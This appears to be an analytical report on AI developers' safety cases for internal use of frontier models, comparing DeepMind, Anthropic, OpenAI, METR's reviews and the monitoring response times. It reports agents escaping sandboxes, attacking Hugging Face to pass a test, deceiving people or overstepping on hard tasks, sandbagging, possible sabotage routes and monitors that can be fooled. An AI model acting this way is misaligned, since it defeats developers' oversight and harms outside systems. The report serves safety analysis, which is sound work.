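Oddly, Buhl and colleagues' invented example of a public model describes its context more fully than DeepMind's case for a real one.

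| | Buhl and colleagues' example (public) | DeepMind's case (internal) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone with a free online account | Unclear: DeepMind's staff or all of Google's |
| What the model can access | No details | No details |
| Oversight | An AI assistant flags suspected violations to a member of staff | "Default" human oversight, with no details |
| Harm to rule out | An event that kills 1,000 or more, at a yearly chance of one in ten million or higher | "Severe harm", with no threshold |
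| When the case expires | When improvements exceed a stated buffer | After four months, for "immediate successors" |

The example's blank entry for access matters less than DeepMind's, because a public chatbot may have little access to anything, while an internal coding agent is useful largely because of what it can access.

DeepMind's informal period of validity covers "immediate successors" to the tested model within four months, which from May 2025 means until about September. DeepMind specifies no measurable condition that would end it sooner. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are working hard to create the capabilities that would defeat the argument. A model that understands its surroundings is a better agent, and the abilities to plan and to understand what other people know help with ordinary work as well as deception. Four months might be reasonable if DeepMind also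 listed the changes that would end the period early, such as a new tool, a new group of users or a jump in test scores.

Developers also keep modifying a model between major releases, and the reviewers note that evidence about one version doesn't automatically apply to the next. This is a bigger problem inside the company, where employees may be using a version that nobody outside will ever see.

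### How much the test results prove

The reviewers rated each piece of evidence by how much more likely it would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if the claim were false. For evidence E and claim C, this is P(E | C) / P(E | not C). Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless, because it is equally likely either way. The reviewers sorted the evidence into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They gave no numbers in their main text, partly because the probabilities are subjective and partly because the tests overlap.

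They found "moderate" confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks and did not reliably show the aware behaviour those tasks measure. They found only "weak" confirmation of the claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter in a real deployment.

An example with invented numbers shows how one result can have such different weight. Suppose a model that is bad at configuration-file tasks fails a test of them 90% of the time, and a model that is good at them fails 20% of the time. A failure is then 4.5 times as likely if the model is bad at these tasks, so seeing one would raise someone's confidence that it is bad at them from 50% to about 82%.

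The same failure is weaker evidence for the broader claim that the model would lack awareness when deployed. If that claim is true, the model again fails 90% of the time. If it is false, the model might still fail 70% of the time, because its awareness may come from prompts, memory and internal documents that the test doesn't provide. The ratio is then about 1.3, so the failure raises confidence from 50% to only about 56%.

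The difference comes entirely from the gap between the test and the deployment. DeepMind could narrow that gap by testing the model with the tools and memory that employees would give it, but it would first have to decide what those are. Defining the context would therefore also help DeepMind get better evidence.

The labels shouldn't carry too much weight. They are the judgement of the two reviewers who did this part of the work. The reviewers valued the exercise because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they found its outputs "not directly useful".

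Another of the reviewers' objections applies to behavioural testing in general. They write that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this by testing a black box. Establishing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion independent trials without a failure.

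This is somewhat unfair to DeepMind, which argued that the model can't do something, not that it rarely does it. Inability can be shown with far fewer trials than rarity, but only if the model was trying to succeed. A model could fail on purpose to hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging, and a model with good situational awareness would be better placed to do this. DeepMind acknowledged the problem but, according to the reviewers, took no measures to rule it out. A model could fail an awareness test because it has little awareness, or because it has enough to fail on purpose.

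### Research paper or basis for a decision

DeepMind's paper had already raised ten of the twenty defeaters on the reviewers' final list. Five of those ten concern oversight: a model might have skills that people can't follow, act faster than people, have more opportunities to do harm, face weaker checks because it writes so much code, or face weaker checks because strong ones cost money. DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

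To address the worry about money, the reviewers suggest limiting the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and treating the safety case as inapplicable wherever those mechanisms are absent. This would also solve most of the problem with "deployment Y". The limit would be easy to write, but the safety case would no longer cover an engineer who turned off the confirmation prompts, and DeepMind would have to find out when that happened.

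It isn't clear that DeepMind meant to base a decision on the paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already public by 9 April 2025, when Fortune (2025) reported on its missing safety report, so outsiders could not have learned why the release was safe from a paper published in May. But the model's official documentation, from June, cites the safety case and states that an experimental version from March had not reached the capability level that triggers an alert under DeepMind's policy. A later version of the policy describes DeepMind's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers read all of this and could not tell whether the safety case had informed the deployment decision.

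If the paper was research, several of the criticisms are weaker, since readers wouldn't expect a paper about new tests to include a hazard log or a numerical risk target. The criticism about context still applies, because a conclusion that a model can't cause severe harm in a deployment has to specify the deployment, whether or not anyone acts on that conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues also praise DeepMind for publishing the argument and releasing the tests, and consider the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying a frontier model. Their position calls for some caution because they deliberately set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter a developer's bias towards its own argument. They also used a demanding standard that one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped create.

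More importantly, they had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the headline claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Asking DeepMind might have settled whether "internal" included the rest of Google. Their findings therefore cover only what DeepMind published, and DeepMind may well have known more. By comparison, Anthropic gave METR unredacted drafts of its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk and answered follow-up questions with nonpublic evidence. Both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result.

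DeepMind doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the review or published a new version of the case, but its later work addresses one of the complaints. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests set directly in Google's internal codebases, whereas researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Claude in outside code that they modified to resemble Anthropic's. Real code should make it harder for a model to recognise a test, and the results are a better guide to what the model would do at work. However, these tests measure whether models tend to scheme, and the safety case was about whether they are able to. The tests could become evidence in a future case, but they don't by themselves define who may use a model or what it may access.

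### Whether the gap is general

The reviewers see the shortcomings as typical of the field. Feakins and colleagues offer some support for this view, because their criticism of the focus on deployment decisions draws on a wider survey. They list thirteen works as examples, including the safety policies of Anthropic and DeepMind. One influential framework, by Clymer and colleagues, applies to a particular "deployment window", though they suggest developers could adapt it to training decisions. Feakins and colleagues illustrate their criticism with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not simply because test flights didn't end in crashes.

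This is only indirect evidence about internal use, which Buhl and colleagues don't discuss. A focus on deployment decisions would neglect internal use only if "deployment" meant release, as it does in their example but not in DeepMind's paper. Their more useful point may be that safety engineers always define the scope of the system and its context before identifying hazards. By that standard, DeepMind's case is missing the first step, and better tests wouldn't replace it.

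Some researchers, however, have sketched arguments about whether an internally deployed model could manipulate a company's own employees. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes how Anthropic spent six months on its pilot report about Claude Opus 4 and gathered information from hundreds of people. Working with real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed. The title counts Anthropic's report as the first of its kind, although DeepMind's paper came out earlier. This suggests that some people in the field saw DeepMind's paper as research rather than a safety case.

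Feakins and colleagues also object to dividing a safety case by stage, as in proposals for a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others and a reviewer needs to see them together. A separate safety argument for internal deployment could have the same fault. For example, if it ignored how training had rewarded a model for cheating, it would miss a reason to restrict the model's permissions.

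The objection holds for free-standing documents, but not for a branch within a single case that the developer maintains for as long as the model is in use. Their own sample argument needs such a branch because it divides the controls on each hazard into development, deployment and post-deployment, and a model that writes its developer's code for months before release doesn't fit neatly into any of the three. A developer who filed that work under "development" could describe the training controls in full without mentioning what the model was allowed to change.

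## What developers now argue about their own internal use

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published a good deal about their internal use since DeepMind's safety case appeared. Anthropic writes reports that argue for a conclusion about the risk from its models, while OpenAI has mostly published rules, descriptions of its safeguards, and figures on how quickly its monitors respond. The same questions apply to both: which models, users, tasks and permissions the argument covers, what the developer claims, what evidence supports the claim, and when the developer has to redo the argument.

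### Anthropic's first reports

Anthropic (2025) finished its pilot report on sabotage risk in October 2025, using evidence gathered up to 20 August. The report was practice for the kind of argument Anthropic expected to need for models that crossed a threshold of AI research ability in its safety policy. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4 was below that threshold, and no decision under the policy depended on the result. METR and an internal team that stress-tests Anthropic's alignment work reviewed the report.

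Anthropic's main claim was that the risk of a model's own actions contributing significantly to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the claim as covering internal and external use of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and future models within a stated scope. One claim can cover both uses, because if their combined risk is very low, so is the risk from each. But the supporting argument then has to work for whichever use is harder to defend.

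The conclusion surprised few people. The blog post *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* treats the report as important mainly for the precedent of a developer producing something like a safety case for one of its own models.

In February 2026 Anthropic applied the same approach to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a *Sabotage Risk Report*, and then to the whole company in the February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026). The *Risk Report* covers all of Anthropic's models, including any it runs only internally, and Anthropic expects to publish a new edition every three to six months. The report defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a future catastrophe. An honest mistake can count if the stakes are high enough.

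Anthropic describes the internal context more fully here than DeepMind did. Its staff used Opus 4.6 more than any other model, including for research, training other models, security and the safeguards on Anthropic's products. Some of this work ran without a human operator. Anthropic also gives a separate alignment assessment for a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses less often, which a report about the public product could easily have left out. It admits that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about how its own staff do.

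The argument has four supporting claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the incentives in training, give little reason to expect dangerous goals.
- Anthropic's alignment tests found no dangerous goals that the model pursues consistently.
- The model could not have undermined those tests.
- The model has limited ability to reason in ways people can't read, and limited ability to carry out long software tasks.

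The claim about the tests depends on the next one, because a clean result means little if the model could have faked it. The claim about ability is a fallback in case the tests missed a bad goal, since the model would still have had trouble acting on it.

Anthropic then considers eight ways sabotage might happen. Six could take place inside Anthropic. A model could do slightly worse work across many safety research tasks (which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging), sabotage a particular piece of safety research, plant backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, escape with its own weights, or run persistently inside the company without permission. The other two are sabotage at another AI developer and sabotage in a major government. So although the February report covers every use of Anthropic's models, its argument about sabotage is mostly about internal use.

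The report also shows what would weaken that argument. At one extreme, where models can't reliably do complex technical work and people closely review and revise everything, Anthropic considers the harm very unlikely. At the other, where models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, much as a senior engineer would, it considers the harm "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how well people monitor them.

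Anthropic had not reached the second case by August, because people still supervised the research that Claude led, but the rise in Claude's share to 26% had brought the company closer to it.

### What METR concluded

In its March 2026 review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, METR accepted the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting subclaims weak. This is a common result when a reviewer checks an argument with many overlapping parts, and it can be reasonable, because the conclusion can still hold without one of its supports if the others are strong enough. But those others might not hold for a later model, so weak subclaims matter more for the next report than for the current one.

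Anthropic gave METR the 11 February version of its report, then a revised version on 3 March, and METR reviewed each separately. METR expected the public report to resemble the second version, and the revised text is the closest thing to a published reply from Anthropic. METR recommends reading its review of the earlier version. This is sensible, because someone who read only the revised report and its review would not learn which problems METR had found in the first version.

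In May METR reviewed a different part of the February *Risk Report*, on the danger of AI automating research and development. Anthropic had rated this risk very low, partly because Opus 4.6 was far from able to fully automate this work. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) questions the survey evidence and objects that the argument overlooks how AI could speed up research without fully automating it. The second objection matters for internal use because a developer's models can make research much faster, and shorten the time available for checking each new model, while people still do some of the work.

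METR used a nonpublic supplement for this review. It included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up the company's research. This gave METR more information than the public had, but Anthropic chose and produced the material.

METR's conclusions, published on 8 May, did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's staff had by then been using an early version of that model for about ten weeks. The February report's conclusions did not apply to it either, since that report focuses on Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated the day of the new model's public announcement in April, addresses it.

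So for six weeks Anthropic used a model that its latest published argument didn't analyse. The company had carried out its 24-hour review first, and it may have had a fuller internal argument. But the dates suggest that it timed the public document to the announcement, even though the risk the document describes had begun with internal use. Updating the argument "every three to six months" doesn't fix this, because a developer would also need to redo it whenever a substantially stronger model entered internal use.

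### Anthropic's August argument

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published the next edition, which covers the period up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

The misalignment section concentrates on Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic describes Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement is smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Anthropic plans to use Model 2 only internally, so no release decision will prompt a safety argument beyond the one for internal use.

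The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* makes eight claims about misalignment. It distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour generally, from context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in certain situations. In simplified form, Anthropic claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about has low expected harm.
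3. Severe pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely.
4. Severe context-dependent misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about has low expected harm.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known misalignment and from unknown context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
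7. Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which harm could happen.
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately builds into a model is low.

The list omits the February argument's claim that the models are bad at long software tasks. Delaney and colleagues' prediction that arguments from lack of capability would fail first seems to be coming true. The only such argument left is the narrower claim about covert abilities.

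Anthropic's argument about pervasive misalignment relies heavily on such misalignment being very unlikely, because Anthropic rates the safeguards as only somewhat likely to work. It bases "very unlikely" on four lines of evidence, each of which it says supports at most "unlikely" by itself: its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of how it trained these particular models, and its alignment tests.

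Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. As an invented example, suppose that experience with earlier models leaves a 20% chance of pervasive misalignment, and that each of the other three lines of evidence is four times as likely if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. If the three are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.4%. If they all share the same blind spot and so count only once, it falls only to about 6%, which is fifteen times higher.

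There is some reason to expect the evidence from earlier models to overlap with the evidence from alignment tests. Earlier models are reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed any misalignment in them, and it judged them partly with alignment tests. If models recognise tests and behave better during them, both lines of evidence become weaker. Anthropic lists this possibility among the limitations of its assessment. It also lists the possibilities that models have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that their abilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale. Anthropic does not rule out these possibilities, which are called defeaters in safety cases.

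The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. The review could well catch errors in reasoning, but it can't do much to settle whether Claude is misaligned, because a misaligned model would have a reason to approve the assessment.

### Where Anthropic separates internal from external use

Anthropic comes closest to a separate safety argument for internal use in its claim about safeguards, which has four branches. The first covers reversible harm from internal use, and the second covers irreversible harm from internal use. The third covers diffuse sandbagging, which is hard to catch because no single piece of work looks bad. The fourth covers external use, where Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment is unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

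For this type of risk, then, Anthropic now considers its own use of its models more dangerous than its customers' use. A safety argument written for the public product would mainly cover the smaller part of that risk.

Separating reversible from irreversible harm also makes sense, because the two need different safeguards. Anthropic divides its internal safeguards into asynchronous monitoring, which examines a model's actions afterwards, and blocking interventions, which can stop an action and include sandboxes, classifiers, protection of model weights and reviews of proposed code changes. Monitoring may be enough when an agent makes a bad change to a test, since the change can be undone the next day, but the theft of model weights has to be stopped before it happens.

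Anthropic's argument depends on these safeguards running wherever staff use the models, but the report contains evidence that they sometimes weren't. Among the report's disclosures, thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents and was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

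These are good changes. If an employee can weaken the protections by accident, then the context in the earlier safety arguments partly describes how the developer intends employees to use its models, so the developer also needs evidence that they actually use them that way.

A second case concerns contractors and biological weapons. Anthropic has classifiers that block help with such weapons, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on contractors' chats until April 2026. The February *Risk Report*, which Anthropic published during those eleven months, lists real-time classifiers among the current protections against biological weapons.

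This is a problem with the argument even if nobody misused those chats. Anthropic had reason to believe the classifiers protected its products, and a reader could easily have assumed they covered everyone. A safety argument that listed each group of users separately would have needed an entry for contractors, and somebody would have had to check it.

METR also reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Anthropic rated the risk higher in the August report than in the practice report, but METR had less material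 to review, because for the practice report it had also seen nonpublic evidence. METR agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for outside evaluators, and it expects later reviews to have different terms.

Other readers have found the argument hard to follow. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) is a blog post written mainly to explain this section of a 186-page report. Its author notes that Anthropic reasoned more formally about misalignment than about automated research or weapons. That is the right priority for internal use, although automated research is an internal risk too.

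### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It is a policy for many models, so it sets out how OpenAI will decide whether a risk is acceptable and doesn't argue that any particular model is safe.

The framework applies to models that OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and only for risks that come from getting around oversight, such as an agent evading a monitor. This excludes many other risks. For example, the framework apparently would not cover an employee using an unreleased model to plan a cyberattack, unless the attack also involved getting around oversight.

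The relevant risk category is loss of control, for which OpenAI defines three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do | Ability to evade oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complex tasks with several steps, but below expert level | Deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests |
| 2 | Long, complex tasks at about the level of a human expert | Reliably evades many kinds of tests, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
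| 3 | Most complex projects better than the best experts, for long periods without help | Monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

OpenAI calls most of this scheme exploratory. The tiers describe a model's capabilities but not the systems it can access. A model stays in the same tier whether it drafts emails or changes training code, though it could do much more harm when changing training code.

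One rule in OpenAI's framework is better than anything in DeepMind's safety case. When OpenAI accepts a risk, it documents a justification, which must include the foreseeable conditions under which it might stop being valid. A new tool or a new group of users could be such a condition. If OpenAI applied this rule to every internal deployment and wrote specific conditions, it would have much of what a bounded safety argument needs. Outsiders would have to see the justifications to judge whether it had done so.

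Measuring risk in similar terms across companies would also help. OpenAI's framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In its February report, Anthropic prioritized forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Weakening a monitor might matter a great deal by Anthropic's measure without causing any incident that OpenAI's would count. The two companies may therefore mean quite different things when they call a risk acceptable or low.

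OpenAI (2026) says its older *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach. A passage in that framework, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, treats internal and external deployment differently. For a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI required safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment.

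The reasoning behind this is fairly clear. Many users outside the company might be malicious, and the model has more access inside it. But large-scale internal use is a poor trigger for the second requirement. Only a few OpenAI staff used the research model that caused most of the trouble in July 2026, so a rule with that trigger would not have applied to it.

### OpenAI's safeguards at each stage

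OpenAI's 28 September proposal for safety cases in frontier training covers the period before internal deployment. By 18 November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced, and it acknowledged that its new requirements slowed releases. For internal deployment, it described a safety review and a general test of whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

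OpenAI's argument centres on this test, which is reasonable because it includes access. During training, when OpenAI is least certain that a model is aligned, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring. It now believes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Once employees start using a model for practical work, OpenAI has to open the sandbox, so it relies more on the model's alignment and on controls built into the surrounding system.

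The problem with that handover is that OpenAI's confidence in a model's alignment comes partly from sandboxed tests during the research stage, but OpenAI relies on that alignment most once the sandbox is gone. This happened with the long-running model that OpenAI paused, whose failures appeared only in internal use. OpenAI used what it learned to write new tests, which should catch the same failures next time, but the next model may fail differently.

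OpenAI answers that it doesn't rely on any single layer of protection. If alignment fails, monitoring should detect the failure. This works if the layers fail for different reasons. OpenAI prefers models that write down their reasoning, since a monitor can then read that a model intends to cheat. If training taught a model to leave such intentions out, alignment and monitoring would get worse together, and OpenAI would have less protection than the number of layers suggests. The company says it measures how easily it can monitor a model, both during training and before deployment, which is the right check to make.

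OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about internal deployment, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves it unclear which deployments get that review.

### How fast OpenAI can respond

OpenAI has published more numbers on monitoring than on anything else about its internal use. All of the figures below are its own.

| Measure | Figure | Type of evidence |
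|---|---|---|
| Alert after the system surfaces a concern | Within 30 minutes | Target |
| Time for staff to rule out a false alarm before they must pause the activity | 30 minutes | Rule for likely violations of critical security boundaries |
| Extra inference compute | About 20% of the activity monitored | Estimate |
| Alert after the July agents escaped their sandbox | About 30 minutes | Replay of recorded activity |
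| Alert after a model in training reached the internet in September | Within 15 minutes | Live incident |
| Start of human review in September | 3 minutes after the alert | Live incident |
| Halt to a model's further output after a stop command | Within 35 seconds | Description of the system |
| Pause after the September incident | 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October | Action taken |

According to Help Net Security, the monitoring uses classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If an investigator finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, safety, security and research staff get an alert.

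If the alert and the staff each take their full 30 minutes, an agent can continue for an hour after the system first detects something. Nearly all of that delay is in deciding whether to use the stop command, which itself adds very little. According to IT之家, OpenAI built the command into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team writing its own off switch.

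An hour may be fast enough for some failures, since OpenAI's paused model took about that long to get out of its sandbox. But the GitHub post that followed would have taken seconds, and OpenAI couldn't undo its effects. For actions like this, a 30-minute target is useful only if the monitor detects the attempt early.

The replay is better evidence than the target because OpenAI ran the new system on the agents' actual actions. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them.

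Still, OpenAI knew what had happened when it built and tested the system, so the replay shows that the new monitoring would catch a repeat. It doesn't show how often the monitoring would miss something unfamiliar, or how many false alarms staff would handle in an ordinary week. It also doesn't test the human response, which failed in the summer when people saw the agents' messages and let the agents continue.

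The September incident tested that part. A model found a mistake in the network settings and got limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alert, a person began to look at it, and OpenAI could investigate while the run was still going. The monitoring worked after the isolation failed, which is what a developer hopes for when it uses several layers of protection. But this is only one case, and it happened during training, when OpenAI was watching unusually closely. METR is due to assess OpenAI's monitoring from the inside, and until it reports, outsiders have only the company's account.

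OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It had already paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer while it strengthened its research systems and kept its largest planned run on hold.

The pauses are strong evidence that OpenAI can stop and is sometimes willing to make real sacrifices to do so. Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale when it paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. But a safety argument needs to include, in advance, the conditions that would cause a pause, and in each of these cases the company decided to pause after something had gone wrong.

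### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

DeepMind's rules now go further than its 2025 safety case. It had tied its safety case reviews to external launches, but the September 2025 version of its safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, extended them to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. DeepMind thus accepts that internal use can need its own safety argument. But its rule has the same weakness as OpenAI's, because a small deployment with wide permissions might not count as large-scale.

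Under its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta does not release a model it puts in its high-risk category, and restricts access to a core research team. This limits who may use the model, but not what the model may do for them, so a small team could still connect it to almost anything. xAI's main public statement on internal use is still its response to the Future of Life Institute's survey of July 2025.

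When the Future of Life Institute repeated its survey in November 2025, companies reported widely varying practices. Its table covers OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai (the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but not Meta. One company had no formal risk management requirements for broad internal deployment, while another required the same effort for internal as for external use.

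OpenAI pointed to its rule for models with Critical capability, and said it had no such models and expected to update its framework before it had any. Nine months later, before finishing the update, it announced that Astra might already have Critical capability. Keeping a promise to write rules before they are needed depends on predicting how fast models will improve, which developers have not been very good at.

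### What METR learned across four companies

The only broad comparison by outsiders is METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. For the report, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results.

METR asked whether a company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

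METR reached this conclusion by looking at capabilities, alignment and safeguards separately. It tested the agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. The agents could finish software projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent. These results support Anthropic's claim that its models lack strong covert abilities, at least for the models of early 2026.

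To assess agents' motives, METR collected incidents from public documents, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It rated each incident by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it tried to hide this. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped to finish, or to look as if they had finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

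The July breach fitted this pattern closely, since the agents attacked Hugging Face to pass a test. It also shows why the claim that a model has no dangerous long-term goals offers only limited reassurance. Anthropic's February argument focused on such goals, while its August argument gives more attention to misalignment that appears only in some situations, such as when an agent is stuck on an impossible task.

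METR also found that the companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be fooled or disabled.

METR considers repeated assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than an assessment of one model at its public release. This seems right for internal use, because models, permissions and monitors all change between releases, and a company-wide assessment can include a model that the company never intends to sell. But each assessment covers a limited period, in this case February and March 2026, so this one could not include the messages that OpenAI's agents began leaving each other in May.

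The table compares what the developers' documents say about internal use. A dash means the document named in that row gives no specific answer.

| Developer and document | Models | Users and tasks | Access and its limits | Oversight | When the argument must be redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Risk Reports* of February and August 2026 | All, including internal-only models; most detail on the strongest | Staff use for research, training, security and safeguards, with and without a human operator | Sandboxes, blocking classifiers and review of code changes | Mostly after the fact, with some blocking | Every 3–6 months |
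| OpenAI, framework of May 2026 and post of 18 November | Frontier models; the framework covers internal use "in some cases" | Employees' practical work | Can include the wider internet, Slack, code and infrastructure | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools | At each new stage; justifications must name conditions that could end them |
| Google DeepMind, safety case of May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and immediate successors | — | — | "Default" human oversight | After four months |
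| Meta, framework of February 2025 | Models in its high-risk category | Core research team; tasks — | — | — | — |
| xAI, survey answers of July 2025 | — | — | — | Logs of all inputs and outputs, kept for at least 30 days | — |

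## What a bounded internal context would have to specify

A developer arguing that an internal use is safe has to describe that use closely enough for someone else to tell what the argument covers. One test is to give two reviewers the description and the record of a real session, and ask whether the description covers the session. If the description is only "internal deployment with default oversight", they have no basis for an answer.

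### What automated vehicles can and can't teach

Makers of automated vehicles face a similar problem. SAE International, the engineering body that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, including geography, type of road, weather and time of day. A robotaxi company might run its cars only on the mapped streets of one city, below 45 miles an hour and never in snow. Its safety argument then has to cover only those conditions, and its evidence has to come from similar ones.

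A highly automated car also needs a plan for reaching the edge of its domain, such as pulling over when snow begins. SACE, the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems in complex environments, applies both ideas more widely. Developers first define the operating context, and later make a separate argument about what the system does outside it.

An internal agent needs both parts too, but unlike a car, which can't change the weather, an agent can change its own surroundings. OpenAI's paused model did this when it found a way out of its sandbox. So the limits have to hold against the system they are meant to contain, and the developer has to test them by having capable models attack them.

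A car can also detect snow with a sensor, but no sensor reliably detects that a coding task has turned into work on a safety monitor. Pulling over is usually safer for a car than driving on, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it in a worse state than if it had finished. For any task that changes a live system, the developer has to work out in advance how the agent can stop safely.

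In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. This is a reason to expect that the limits will sometimes be wrong, and to plan for this.

### The eleven parts of an internal system

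Before setting limits, a developer has to know what they apply to. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes a model of a typical internal system, which Barrett and colleagues built because DeepMind had not published one. The reviewers' text arranges the system's eleven components in four layers. Their list is easier to follow and has five groups, because it separates the tools from the safety controls.

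Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a nightly test keeps failing. The human layer consists of the person who sets the task and the person who reviews the result. Barrett and colleagues separately identify the authority to intervene by blocking an action, revoking access or taking the system offline. If the engineer holds all these roles, the person who most wants the test fixed also decides whether the agent has gone too far.

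The orchestration layer carries out the request using three components. A scaffold calls the model repeatedly and passes it the result of each step. Another component assembles the prompt, adding instructions, files and perhaps internal documentation. A memory store keeps notes between steps, and sometimes between sessions. If the model saves a password in its notes during one session, it may find the password in a later session with a different task.

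The inference layer has a single component, the language model. It reads what the orchestration layer provides and produces text, which may include a command to run.

That command has no effect until it passes through the tool gateway, the only component in the tool layer. The gateway runs code, operates the command line and calls other services, so the gateway is a good place to block an action before it does harm.

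The last four components are safety controls. An access policy determines what the gateway may carry out, monitors check for signs of trouble, logs record what happened, and an escalation procedure sends alerts to someone who can respond. These components depend on each other. A monitor that works from the logs will miss whatever the logs leave out, and an alert does little good if nobody is on duty to receive it.

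Testing the model alone covers only one of these eleven parts, so the results can't establish whether the whole system is safe, even though the model may well contribute more risk than any other part. A model could pass every test and still delete the wrong database because the prompt contained an outdated instruction, the access policy gave the agent the wrong account and nobody was watching. A model that did badly in the tests might be safe enough behind a gateway that only lets it read files.

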